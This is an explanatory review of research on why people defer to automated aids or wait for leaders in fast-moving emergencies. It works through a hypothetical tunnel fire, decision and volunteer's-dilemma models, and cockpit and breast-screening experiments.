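# Deferring to machines and waiting for leaders in fast-moving emergencies

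## What it means to defer, and what it means to wait

In an emergency, people defer when they adopt the judgement of a machine or another person in place of their own, as when a pilot follows a warning display or a nurse follows a consultant. They wait for direction when they hold back from an action they could take because no instruction or signal has come, as when an audience stays seated until told over a loudspeaker to leave. A remedy for one can make the other worse. For example, an operator who learns to check every alarm with a supervisor defers less to the alarm but waits more for direction.

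### An invented emergency

In an invented case, an operator monitors a two-kilometre road tunnel with traffic in both directions. The fire panel sounds, indicates a fire near the east portal and recommends running the fans so that the smoke leaves by the east. The panel is a decision aid, a system that raises alerts or recommends actions while a person keeps the final decision. But the cameras show smoke near the west portal and forty cars queued in the middle of the tunnel. Running the fans as recommended would blow the smoke east over all of them. The operator has about a minute to decide and full authority to start the fans.

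The operator can accept the panel's recommendation. They can ring the supervisor and do what the supervisor says, though this may be no better, since the supervisor is at home and cannot see the cameras. They can trust the cameras and blow the smoke west. Or they can leave the fans off until somebody calls.

An operator who blows the smoke east has followed wrong guidance, and a more accurate panel would have prevented the mistake. But a more accurate panel might not help an operator who has seen where the smoke is and still leaves the fans off while the supervisor's phone rings, because that operator's mistake is failing to act without guidance.

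Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, call the first sort of trouble automation bias when the source is a machine. The person uses the machine's output instead of checking the available information. A commission error is following a wrong automated recommendation despite available contrary information, as when the operator blows the smoke east. An omission error is failing to act on a problem because the machine gave no alert, as would happen if the panel showed no alert and the operator, busy with a breakdown report, never looked up at the smoke on the screens.

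Omission errors can resemble waiting, and the literature does not always distinguish the two. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five experiments, Skitka describes people who fail to notice a problem because the aid failed to detect it. The older definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) take as their starting point in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, covers anyone who fails to act because the system gave no prompt, including an operator who noticed the problem. One of Skitka's experiments counted any response as awareness and no response as an error, so its scoring could not distinguish a participant who noticed the problem and held back from one who never noticed. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, use "omission" to mean nearly the opposite, a failure to act on an accurate signal.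 Omission rates from different papers may therefore not measure the same thing.

Automation complacency is the habit of checking an automated system less often than its known fallibility calls for. Merritt and colleagues find that most definitions share three elements: a person who monitors an automated system, monitoring below some normative rate, and a resulting failure of performance. They object to the last element because, if only a failure can reveal complacency, the concept is partly defined by the outcome it is supposed to explain. Two tunnel operators who each glance at the cameras once an hour have the same habit, even if a fire breaks out on only one of their shifts. Comparing the rate of checking with an optimal rate avoids this circularity, but it requires working out the optimum, which depends on how often the machine fails, how serious a missed failure would be and what else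 the person has to do. For a very reliable machine and a busy operator, the optimum may be quite low.

### Obeying an alarm and relying on its silence

A person can trust an alarm in two ways. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means not taking precautions while it is silent. Many authors use "reliance" more loosely, for any dependence on a machine. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) raised the distinction as a possibility, and three years later Meyer built a general analysis of warnings on it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

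The single word "trust" is too vague to describe how people should treat both a panel's alarms and its silences. Suppose the tunnel panel takes 100,000 readings, and a fire is burning during 100 of them. The panel detects the fire in 99 of those 100 readings. It also gives a false alarm in 1% of the other 99,900, or 999 times. Of its 1,098 alarms, 99 are real, so the probability of a fire given an alarm (the positive predictive value) is about 9%. Only one of its 98,902 silences is wrong. An operator therefore has good reason to doubt an alarm from this panel, but almost no reason to doubt its silence. Even a 9% chance of fire may justify closing the tunnel, because the right decision also depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

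People make a commission error when they comply with a false alarm, and an omission error when they rely on a system's silence and miss a real problem. In practice, compliance and reliance are not fully independent, since false alarms can also make people less willing to trust the system when it is silent.

The silence of a good fire alarm is evidence that there is no fire. An operator waiting for a supervisor may also treat silence as a reason not to act, even though it is evidence of very little when the supervisor is at home and has not picked up the phone.

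### Weak and strong automation bias

Two operators can make the same commission error for quite different reasons. One blows the smoke east without looking at the cameras. The other sees on the cameras that the smoke is in the west and blows it east anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first case weak automation bias and the second strong. Weak bias overlaps heavily with complacency, and they regard it as a kind of negligence. They argue that strong bias involves epistemic deference, by which they mean treating another's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because of its source. A prompt to look at the cameras might help the first operator, but it would not help the second, who has already looked.

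Both kinds require that contrary evidence was accessible. For Jovchevski and colleagues, this means that a person with the expertise of the role, making a proper effort, could have recognised the evidence as contradictory without undue burden. Its presence somewhere in the system is not enough. They apply this standard to Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used to list targets in the Gaza war and whose output analysts reportedly approved within seconds. To the extent that the analysts had no time to verify the output, Jovchevski and colleagues attribute the resulting deaths to wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias.

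This definition complicates the question of whether haste increases automation bias. When people have too little time to check a machine's advice, they still make errors by following it, but those errors no longer count as bias. A study of haste therefore needs to report how often people followed wrong advice and, separately, whether they could have known it was wrong.

Jovchevski and colleagues define overtrust as a mismatch between how far a person relies on a system and how good the system is. The person's confidence may cause the mismatch but isn't part of the definition. This is their reply to a sceptic who may doubt that strong automation bias exists. On the sceptic's view, people who drop their own answer for the machine's were perhaps never sure of it, in which case following a system with a good record is sensible. The only clear cases left would be people who obey the machine even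 when nearly certain it is wrong, and there may be very few of those. Jovchevski and colleagues add the case of a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant with irregular income to be creditworthy. The officer knows that the scoring system learned from data with too few such applicants, but still accepts its "high-risk" label because the system has usually been right.

The loan officer is a convincing example because the officer knew of a specific defect that applied to the case. The general reply is weaker. Jovchevski and colleagues propose to detect miscalibrated trust by checking whether decisions were right or wrong, but anyone who follows a usually reliable system will sometimes make a mistake by following it, and that alone does not show that they trusted it too much.

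They also note that people can follow a machine without believing it. In one survey they cite, Canadian judges and lawyers preferred to use risk-assessment tools that many of them did not think particularly reliable, because using them lowered the professional risk of the decision. An operator might likewise accept the panel's advice to protect themselves in a later inquiry, and an observer could not distinguish this from trust.

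### When deference is a mistake

Deference is an error only when the guidance is worse than the judgment the person could have made in the time available. Jovchevski and colleagues similarly allow that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people at a task they cannot check, either at all or in a reasonable time.

Suppose the fire must be at one end of the tunnel or the other, the panel picks the right end 95% of the time, and an operator who takes one hurried look at the cameras is right 85% of the time. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent. They disagree when the panel is right and the operator wrong (0.95 × 0.15 = 0.1425) or when the panel is wrong and the operator right (0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425). When they disagree, the panel is therefore right 77% of the time, and the operator should follow it despite what they saw on the cameras. If the operator instead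 has time for a careful look that is right 99% of the time, the panel is right in only 16% of disagreements, and following it would be a bad mistake.

People with less time cannot examine a situation as well, so it is more reasonable for them to defer. Following machines more when hurried therefore does not by itself show that people are behaving badly.

The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgement, although some studies count any rejection of correct advice. For numerical judgements, researchers often measure the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from a first estimate divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. An operator who thinks the smoke will reach the cars in ten minutes, hears "four" and settles on seven has a weight of advice of 0.5, where 0 is no movement and 1 is full adoption.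 The measure does not show whether the person should have moved.

Waiting should be judged the same way. It is a mistake when the delay does more harm than the instruction is likely to prevent. If a fire crew has already entered from the west, an operator who starts the fans without checking could kill them, so a ten-second delay to call the crew would be justified.

### Haste, stress, workload and uncertainty

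The term "fast-moving emergency" combines four conditions, each of which can occur without the others. Time pressure means having so little time to decide that a person must skip checks they would otherwise make. Acute stress is a response to a present threat with something at stake; an operator whose brother is in the queue of cars may feel it even if the smoke is half an hour away. Workload is the burden of everything the person has to handle, such as two ringing phones and a broken-down lorry at the other end. Uncertainty is not knowing what is going on or what will work, and even a calm operator with an hour to spare would be very uncertain with one blurred camera.

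*Stress, Cognition, and Human Performance* (Staal, 2004), a review for NASA, reports that researchers have never agreed on a definition of stress. It adopts one in which stress depends on how a person perceives a demand, their ability to cope with it, and how much coping matters. By that definition, a deadline is a physical boundary rather than stress itself. It directly affects what a person can get done, and may or may not also make them anxious. Staal finds that research on time pressure rarely separates the direct effect from the anxiety, so the review doesn't try to either. Experimenters also create time pressure in different ways. Some cut the time available, while others only tell people to hurry.

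Definitions of workload also vary. Some researchers use "task load" for what the job imposes and "workload" for what the person experiences. Svenson and Maule, in *Time Pressure and Stress in Human Judgment and Decision Making*, cite occupational studies that treat time pressure as a central component of workload. One model that Staal describes reduces every influence on workload to time pressure. It divides the task load by the rate at which a person can process it to get the decision time, then divides that by the time available. For example, checking eight camera views at five seconds each takes 40 seconds. If only 20 seconds are available, the time pressure is 2, and half the views go unchecked. In this model, doubling the number of cameras has the same effect as halving the time available. The effects may differ for the operator, who can postpone a less urgent task but has no way to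 delay the smoke.

*Stressed decision makers and use of decision aids*, a literature review, treats decision making as inherently stressful, partly because its outcomes are uncertain, so stress and uncertainty overlap. Lipshitz and Strauss (1997) create a more serious overlap in *Coping with Uncertainty* by defining uncertainty as a sense of doubt that blocks or delays action. This is a reasonable description of how it feels to be unsure in the middle of a job, but it makes the claim that uncertainty causes people to wait true by definition. To test that claim, a researcher has to measure doubt separately from delay.

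### Where the research came from

Research on deference to machines began with cockpits and control rooms. Airlines and regulators automated flight systems to reduce human error, and by the 1990s psychologists such as Skitka and Mosier were asking whether automation also caused new errors. The vocabulary has since spread to medicine and AI. In an international review of AI safety, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) name automation bias and the limited speed of human decisions as weaknesses of human oversight. A second line of research, the social psychology of groups under threat, is mostly about people and rank. Its centralisation of authority hypothesis is that under threat subordinates defer more and leaders listen less. The rival hypothesis, increased receptivity, is that everyone, including leaders, accepts more input from others. Aviation drew on both lines of research, because a cockpit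 has a captain as well as an autopilot, and it contributed the idea of an authority gradient, the difference in rank or status that makes it hard for a junior to challenge a senior.

Neither tradition set out to study haste, deference and waiting together, so the evidence has to come from several places. Testing whether speed increases deference requires giving people the same task under different time limits, with advice that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, because people who follow all advice more closely may be doing better overall. Testing whether people defer to leaders in particular requires giving them the same advice from a leader, an equal and a machine, and distinguishing juniors who agree from those who merely keep quiet. Tests of failure-exposure training, in which people encounter a machine's real errors instead of only hearing that it can err, need to check whether people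 learn to reject bad advice without also rejecting good advice. Crew resource management, which began in aviation, teaches communication, mutual monitoring and how to challenge a superior. Tests of it also need to check whether juniors who have learned to speak up will act when there is nobody to speak to.

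## Theories of why speed and threat make people defer or wait

Haste can make deference reasonable, so a theory of bias has to explain why people defer or wait more than their situation justifies. To test such a theory, a researcher first has to work out how much deferring or waiting the situation justifies.

### How much deference haste justifies

Suppose a tunnel operator must decide which end of the tunnel a fire is at. The operator is right 90% of the time with time to study the cameras, but only 65% of the time in a hurry. The panel is right 80% of the time in both cases. If the operator can use only one source, they should rely on their own reading of the cameras when they have time and on the panel when they don't.

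Usually, though, the operator can combine the two. Suppose a quick glance at one camera exposes 75% of the panel's errors but also leads the operator to reject 5% of its correct advice. There are only two ends to choose from, so an operator who rejects wrong advice chooses the right end. The operator correctly accepts the panel's advice in 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of fires and correctly rejects it in another 0.20 × 0.75 = 15%. The glance therefore raises the share of right decisions to 91%, from 80% when the operator follows the panel unchecked. But if the delay reduces the value of a right decision by more than about 12%, the operator should skip the glance.

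The gain from checking depends heavily on these assumptions. If haste makes the glance less reliable, so that it catches only 40% of the errors and rejects 10% of the good advice, the eight points gained are cancelled by eight lost. If the glance is as good as before but the panel is right 98% of the time, checking lowers accuracy to about 95%, because the operator rejects more good advice than bad. A glance this reliable helps only when the panel is wrong more than about 6% of the time. If the fire could be in any of three places, an operator who catches an error still has to guess between the other two, which cuts the gain from 11 points to 3.5.

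An experimenter who wants to show excessive deference therefore has to show that people skipped a check that was worth its delay.

### Limited attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explain why people skip checks on automation mainly by where their attention goes. They reviewed studies of automation complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated as separate problems, and proposed one model for both.

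The model starts with "complacency potential", a person's readiness to leave a machine unwatched. This depends on the person's attitude to technology and on the machine's record, so a panel that has worked steadily for months raises it. Whether this readiness turns into neglect depends on the operator's other tasks. When two phones are ringing and a lorry has broken down, the operator attends to them instead of the cameras, since the panel seems to be detecting fires adequately. They may stop looking at the cameras, or look without taking in what they show. Either way they lose track of the situation, and nobody notices as long as the panel is right. The operator makes an omission error by missing a fire that the panel missed, and a commission error by following the panel when it points to the wrong end.

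The outcome then affects how readily the operator neglects the cameras next time. Each unchecked decision that turns out well makes checking look unnecessary, and a visible failure does the reverse. But failures are rare, so an operator who never checks will mostly learn, wrongly, that checking is unnecessary. If the panel is wrong once in 200 uses, that operator has about a 61% chance of getting through the next hundred uses without a bad result.

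In the studies that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, complacency appeared when manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not cure it. (They also concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias.)

If people defer to the panel because they lack the attention to check it, a short deadline should increase errors most when they have several jobs at once. An operator who only has to compare the panel with the cameras should make fewer errors on the same deadline, and showing a picture of the smoke right beside the recommendation should prevent many of the remaining errors. It would count against this explanation if hurried people followed the panel but could afterwards describe the picture that contradicted it. Eye-tracking alone can't test this because, on this account, people can look at a picture without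 taking it in, so the experimenter also has to ask them what they saw.

### Saving effort and sharing blame

People also skip checks they have the capacity to make, because checking takes effort. In *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation* (2003), De Dreu proposed that time pressure reduces both people's motivation and their opportunity to process information carefully. The study found that negotiators under time pressure processed information less systematically and relied more on rules of thumb. Negotiators decide what to demand rather than whether to believe an adviser, so this finding supports the effort theory of deference only by analogy.

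An overloaded operator and an unwilling one look the same from outside, but incentives should affect them differently. A bonus for accuracy should make an unwilling operator check the cameras, but should do much less for one who is already handling four tasks. The effort theory also doesn't always predict that people will follow the machine. Obeying an alarm takes more work than ignoring it if the operator then has to close the tunnel, ring the fire service and write a report. If people under pressure are saving effort, pressure should make them more likely to ignore that alarm.

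People may also defer in order to hand over responsibility. An operator who follows the panel and is wrong can share the blame with whoever installed it, as the Canadian judges and lawyers could with their risk-assessment tools. If this theory is right, people's actions should differ from their private beliefs. An operator who blows the smoke east for self-protection would still answer "west" in an anonymous poll, while one who never looked at the cameras would have no separate opinion to report. Deference should also fall when the operator alone answers for the result, and a short deadline should matter little if nobody will hold an inquiry.

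The same wish to avoid blame can make people wait, since an operator who leaves the fans off until the supervisor calls can't be blamed for running them in the wrong direction. But inquiries also blame people for delay. The theory therefore predicts waiting only where people expect more trouble for a wrong action than for a late one. Researchers can find out whether people expect this by asking them before an emergency.

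### Threat and the chain of command

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued that a threat to the vital interests of a person, group or organisation restricts information, because people attend to less and use fewer channels. It also constricts control, because influence becomes concentrated among fewer, more senior people. Together, these effects push people towards the response they have learned best. A tunnel crew under threat would watch fewer screens, refer the decision upwards and run the fans as they always do in drills.

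Staw and colleagues did not think rigidity was always bad. If a fire resembles earlier fires, the drill is probably right. Rigidity does harm when the situation has changed so much that the old response no longer fits.

The theory also has a condition that later users tend to forget. People rally behind their leader when they think that the threat comes from outside and that they can beat it. When they blame the group's own failings, or expect to lose, cohesion should fall, dissent appear and control loosen. An aircrew that blames a storm should therefore rally behind the captain, and a crew that blames the captain's own mistake should start to challenge the captain. But if a crew fails to rally, a defender of the theory can always say that it must have blamed itself. To rule this out, researchers have to record what people think the threat is before they measure who defers to whom. More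 than forty years after the theory was proposed, *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers had applied it widely without keeping closely to its assumptions, and still called for clarity about which threats produce rigidity.

The original argument synthesized older work and presented no new data. Much of the evidence about individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s, and Staw and colleagues acknowledged that the studies they combined did not all define threat or control in the same way. But the synthesis did suggest another explanation for groupthink. The psychologist Irving Janis had blamed some disastrous policy decisions on group cohesion. Staw and colleagues pointed out that every one of those cases also involved an external threat, so threat may have been the initial cause.

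In *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, Driskell and Salas (1991) applied the idea to small groups and contrasted centralisation of authority with increased receptivity.

Both hypotheses predict that subordinates defer more under stress, so much of the older evidence cannot distinguish between them. Driskell and Salas cite a 1958 experiment by Hamblin, in which groups accepted more of their leader's suggestions during periods of stress, and a 1954 account by Janis of disaster victims who obeyed authority almost automatically. They also cite Hertzler, who found in 1940 that practically every dictatorship he examined, from Caesar's to Napoleon's, had followed a period of stress or emergency. Hertzler's evidence is limited because it leaves out emergencies that did not end in a dictatorship.

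The hypotheses differ on whether leaders under stress listen less or more, and the earlier evidence leaned towards more. Torrance observed that leaders of military teams sought other people's judgement more under stress. In 1955, Lanzetta put four-person groups under stress and found that members asked for opinions more and competed less for the lead. Driskell and Salas's own experiment also supported the view that leaders listen more.

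Receptivity concerns how much people accept from others, but an emergency can also go wrong because people offer too little. Helmreich observed that airline crews under high stress rely more on the captain and volunteer less information. Flight records include cases in which a junior crew member never told the captain something the captain needed to know, so the captain's willingness to listen could not help. These cases fit centralisation well, but they do not refute the claim that captains under stress become better listeners.

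### The wish for a definite answer

The social psychologist Arie Kruglanski starts from the need for closure, the desire for a definite answer to a question, whatever that answer is. In *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996), Kruglanski and Webster treat it as both a lasting trait, stronger in some people than in others, and a state that circumstances can bring on. It leads people to "seize" on an answer as soon as they can get one, then "freeze" on it and resist reopening the question. In *The Need for Closure*, Kruglanski lists time pressure, fatigue, noise and alcohol among the conditions that can close people's minds.

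On this theory, speed should increase deference to early advice and reduce deference to late advice. A hurried operator who hears the panel's advice before forming a view should seize on it, while one who has already decided that the fire is in the west should freeze on that view and reject the panel's advice, even when the panel is right. This is the theory's most distinctive prediction, and it would be false if the order made no difference. The theory also predicts less waiting than the blame theory does, because waiting prolongs the uncertainty that a hurried person wants to end.

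Kruglanski and colleagues extended the theory to groups in *Groups as epistemic providers* (2006). A group can give its members settled answers only if they agree, so the theory predicts that people who want closure will press for uniformity, reject dissenters and welcome autocratic leaders. *Autocracy bias in informal groups under need for closure* (2003) offers some support. In the first of its two experiments, groups whose members scored high on a questionnaire measure of the need for closure shared the conversation less evenly, and members with an autocratic style dominated it and had more influence.

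De Grada, Kruglanski and colleagues (1999), in *Motivated cognition and group interaction*, also used time pressure to induce the need for closure, in four-person groups playing a company committee that had to divide a bonus among employees. This method makes sense if one already accepts that deadlines work through this motive, but a deadline also leaves less time to take in information, so limited attention could produce the same change in behaviour. An experiment on haste supports Kruglanski's theory in particular only if it measures the wish for an answer separately from the time available to find one, which a questionnaire can do and a deadline alone cannot.

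### Leaders who resemble the group

Centralisation implies that influence under threat moves to whoever is already in charge, whereas Michael Hogg, another social psychologist, expects it to move to whoever is most typical of the group. He argues that people who feel uncertain rely on their group membership to work out how to think and act, so they listen to the members who best embody the group's norms.

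Hogg's team tested this in the laboratory and on Outward Bound courses, where small groups of strangers spent three weeks surviving in the Australian bush. According to the University of Queensland's *Leadership lost in groups under pressure* (2000), the groups often overlooked the people with the best leadership skills in favour of people who fitted in. But all the bush groups were under stress, so the field test does not show that stress caused the preference, and calm groups may well choose likeable, typical leaders too.

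The theory is also easier to apply to strangers in the bush than to a control room, which already has an appointed supervisor when an emergency begins. In a control room, it would predict that people under threat obey an outsider sent in to take command less than a long-serving colleague of the same rank and ability. It gives no reason to expect more deference to a machine, which is not a member of the group. If threat raised deference to the panel and to a typical colleague equally, something other than group membership would have to explain it.

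### When waiting pays

Waiting also has to be judged against a baseline. Suppose the operator can start the fans now and be right 65% of the time, or wait two minutes for the supervisor, whose instruction would be right 90% of the time. The fire grows during the wait, so a right decision made two minutes late is worth 14% less than one made immediately.

If the instruction comes, waiting is worth 0.90 × 0.86 = 0.774, where 1 is the value of a prompt, right decision. If it doesn't, the operator acts alone and late, which is worth 0.65 × 0.86 = 0.559. With a probability *p* that the instruction comes, waiting is worth 0.559 + 0.215*p* on average. Acting now is worth 0.65, so waiting is better only if *p* is above about 42%.

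That threshold assumes the operator will act after two minutes even without an instruction. If the operator will never act without one, waiting is worth 0.774*p*, and *p* must exceed 84% to justify it. After two minutes without an instruction, the operator has to decide again. If waiting another two minutes would lose another 14%, the threshold is still 42%, but the supervisor's silence is now a reason to think that no instruction is coming.

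Waiting is much easier to justify if the operator spends the two minutes studying the cameras. If this raises their own accuracy to 75%, a 4% chance of an instruction is enough. The model also gives a wrong decision a value of zero, although running the fans the wrong way could kill people. If a wrong decision does as much harm as a prompt, correct one does good, the threshold drops from 42% to about 20%. An observer would therefore need to know what the operator was looking at, how likely a call was and what the operator meant to do if none came before judging that standing still for two minutes was a mistake.

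### Why many people can wait for each other

People also wait for someone else to go first, whoever that is. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann gave this problem its standard form in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), which describes a game where everybody benefits if at least one person volunteers, but volunteering means giving something up.

In a simple model, *n* operators in one control room hear the same alarm, and any of them can close the tunnel. If at least one does, each gets a benefit *b*, but whoever closes it also incurs a loss *c*, perhaps the trouble of explaining the closure afterwards. Because *c* is smaller than *b*, an operator alone would close the tunnel at once, but when colleagues are present, each would rather somebody else did it.

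Let *q* be the probability that any one operator holds back. An operator who acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. An operator who holds back gets *b* unless all the others also hold back, so the average payoff from holding back is *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)). If everyone uses the same strategy, the only stable value of *q* is the one that makes these two payoffs equal, so *q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*. The probability that all *n* hold back is then (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

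If the cost of acting, *c*, is a quarter of the benefit, *b*, two operators each hold back 25% of the time, and nobody acts in about 6% of emergencies. Ten operators each hold back 86% of the time, and nobody acts in 21%. The eight extra people make the tunnel less safe, even though none of them is frightened, confused or deferential. Each person's expected payoff is still *b* − *c*, the same as if they always acted.

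The model assumes that the operators all face the same costs and benefits and know it, choose at the same moment without speaking, care about the result, and use the same strategy. The game also has equilibria in which one particular person always acts and the others never do. These are more efficient, but the group needs some way to settle who that person is. Diekmann found that there is a definite answer to what a rational player should do only if the players can communicate freely. In a real control room, rank may settle the matter without discussion, because if everybody expects the supervisor to act, it is reasonable for everybody else to hold back. This arrangement fails if the supervisor is at home and doesn't know there is a fire.

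*The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) extends the volunteer's dilemma so that bystanders can act at any moment and the victim's losses mount until somebody does. Let *c* be a bystander's loss from acting and *d* their loss from one more period of delay. Each of *n* bystanders then acts in a given period with probability 1 − (*c*/(*c* + *d*))^(1/(*n* − 1)). With two bystanders, periods of one second and *c* = 4, each acts with a probability of 20% per second if *d* = 1 and 50% if *d* = 4. A faster emergency should therefore make people wait less for each other, whereas centralisation would suggest that they wait more.

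Campos-Mercade tested the effect of group size with 80 participants in Copenhagen. A "victim" started each round with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander gave up 4 points to stop the loss. Each bystander chose in advance how long to wait. When alone, 61% chose to help immediately, compared with 18% with one other bystander and 11% with three others. This drop came mostly from people choosing to help later rather than not at all, which Campos-Mercade takes as evidence that they were hoping someone else would help. If they had felt less responsible in a larger group, more of them should have refused outright.

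The victims nevertheless did better in larger groups. A lone bystander helped in 75% of rounds, a pair in 93% and a group of four in 98%. The model wrongly predicts the reverse because it assumes that everyone cares equally. About 30% of the bystanders never helped, so a lone bystander was quite likely to be one of them, while a group of four almost always included someone willing. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) also found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but that groups with no volunteer became rarer. Even the individual effect may not hold at every size. In *Yes, I’ll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker ran the game with groups of 3 to about 100 people, and the individual volunteering rate did not fall steadily as groups grew. The model therefore explains reasonably well why one person hesitates in a small group, but it is poor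 at predicting whether anybody will act.

Campos-Mercade's bystanders also knew exactly how much trouble the victim was in. People who smell smoke in a theatre don't know how serious the danger is, and psychologists have two further explanations for why they sit still. Each person may take the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong, which is called pluralistic ignorance, or may fear looking foolish if the alarm is false. A clear announcement that the fire is real should remove both causes. The volunteer's dilemma would remain, because everyone could still hope that somebody else would fetch the extinguisher unless a particular person was told to do it.

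### What each theory predicts

| Theory | What should happen under haste or threat | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited attention | People miss contrary information, mainly when other tasks compete | People who took in the contrary information follow the machine just as often |
| Saving effort | People choose whatever is least work, including ignoring a laborious alarm | Rewards for accuracy do not increase checking, even among people with capacity to spare |
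| Handing over responsibility | People follow or wait where this reduces blame, and may privately disagree | Sole accountability changes nothing, and anonymous answers match public ones |
| Centralisation of authority | Subordinates defer more and leaders listen less, if the threat is external and beatable | Leaders facing such a threat accept more input |
| Increased receptivity | Everyone accepts more input, leaders included | Leaders accept less input |
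| Need for closure | People adopt an early answer and then resist changing it | The order in which advice arrives makes no difference |
| Group-typical leaders | Influence moves towards the most typical members | Typical members gain no influence compared with calm conditions |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Each person holds back more when others could act, and less when delay is costly | Individuals act just as quickly in company as alone |

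## Laboratory experiments on following automated advice

Most laboratory experiments on deference to machines give all participants the same amount of time, and some set no limit. They show how often people follow wrong advice, but not whether time pressure makes them follow it more often.

### A simulated cockpit

The first of the five experiments in Skitka's report to NASA compared people with and without an automated aid. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick also published it as a journal article. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning about modern cockpits.

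Eighty students each spent just over an hour with a program that imitates a pilot's monitoring work. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons to respond to 100 events, in which their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if the student did nothing, and this deadline was the same for everyone.

Half the students also had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It gave no alert for six of the events and a wrong instruction for six others. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them the map and gauges were always accurate.

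Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. About 23% of them followed all six, and only one student followed none. Even so, they did better overall:

| Events | Average right with the aid | Average right without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
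| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The "about 6" is the unaided students' total minus their other scores. That is a suspiciously perfect score for students who got 18% of the ordinary events wrong, probably because an error on these six events meant doing what the aid said, which students without an aid could not do. The aid's true advantage was therefore probably a little larger than five events in 100. A worse aid would offer less advantage. If students reacted to each failure in the same way, the advantage on these scores would disappear at about ten unannounced events and ten wrong instructions per hundred.

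The omission errors are good evidence of excessive deference because the students could have avoided them. The unaided group had the same joystick task and noticed nearly all of the same six events. The students with the aid followed the target no better than the others, so the attention they saved had no visible benefit.

On average, the students underrated the aid. Its alerts and its instructions were each right 94% of the time, but the students' average estimate for both was about 82%. Students who thought more of its instructions were wrong followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). One sentence in the report's discussion reverses this relationship, but the table of correlations is clear. The strongest correlation (0.66) was between following wrong instructions and agreeing afterwards that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility". This fits the theory that people defer to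 hand over responsibility, although students who had followed the aid all along may simply have been describing what they did.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to change how accountable professional pilots felt in simulated flights. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

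### Whether people fail to look

A student who follows an automated aid's wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauge, or may have looked but believed the aid. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with three written scenarios that gave readers the information from both sources.

In the first experiment, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine plane. After a loud bang, the computer reports that engine 1 is on fire, while the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of this scenario, which varied how often the computer and the gauges were right and how far away the nearest airport was. Two other groups, of 69 and 61 students, made similar choices about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor.

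On average, people didn't favour the computer in any of the three scenarios, as they should have if people discount other evidence when a computer contradicts it. In the plane scenario, most followed whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable, people split about evenly between them. Skitka concluded that people in the flight task had failed to check the gauges, rather than checking them and preferring the aid.

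That reading is plausible, but the scenarios don't establish it. They gave students exact reliability figures, ensured that they understood both messages, and left them with nothing else to do. A student who was busy following a moving target might still glance at a gauge and give it too little weight. The averages also hide differences between students. In the plane scenario, scores clustered on either side of zero, so some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges.

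Eye-tracking gives more direct evidence and complicates Skitka's conclusion. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) followed the gaze of ten experienced breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI, then the same cases with it six weeks later. Among the cancers the AI failed to mark, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%. Yet the rate at which their eyes settled on a spot fell only from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. They were still looking at the images, though the rate doesn't show whether they looked in the right place.

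The AI may not have caused all of that fall. On healthy cases that it wrongly marked as suspicious, readers became more accurate, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%. The reading with AI always came second, and both changes would have occurred if readers had become more reluctant to report cancer by then. But AI can help readers and still make them miss cancers. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) announced another eye-tracking study in which AI support improved radiologists' accuracy and drew their attention to suspicious areas. This leaves less attention for the rest of the image, which may contain a cancer that the AI missed.

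Researchers can also ask people what they saw, but the answers may be unreliable. The pilots Mosier and colleagues studied tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected but that had not been there.

### A preference for doing something

The aid in the flight task usually told students to press a button when the gauges implied they should press a different one or do nothing. Some of their commission errors may therefore reflect a preference for action rather than trust in the machine. Skitka tested this in the car and reactor scenarios by varying which source raised the alarm.

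In the reactor scenario, students shut the reactor down about as often when only the computer reported overheating (about 68% of choices) as when only the gauges did (69%). They preferred shutting down more strongly when ignoring a real fault could release radioactivity. In the car scenario, students tended to stop in a safe neighbourhood, even when the warning came from the less reliable source, but showed no clear preference in a dangerous one.

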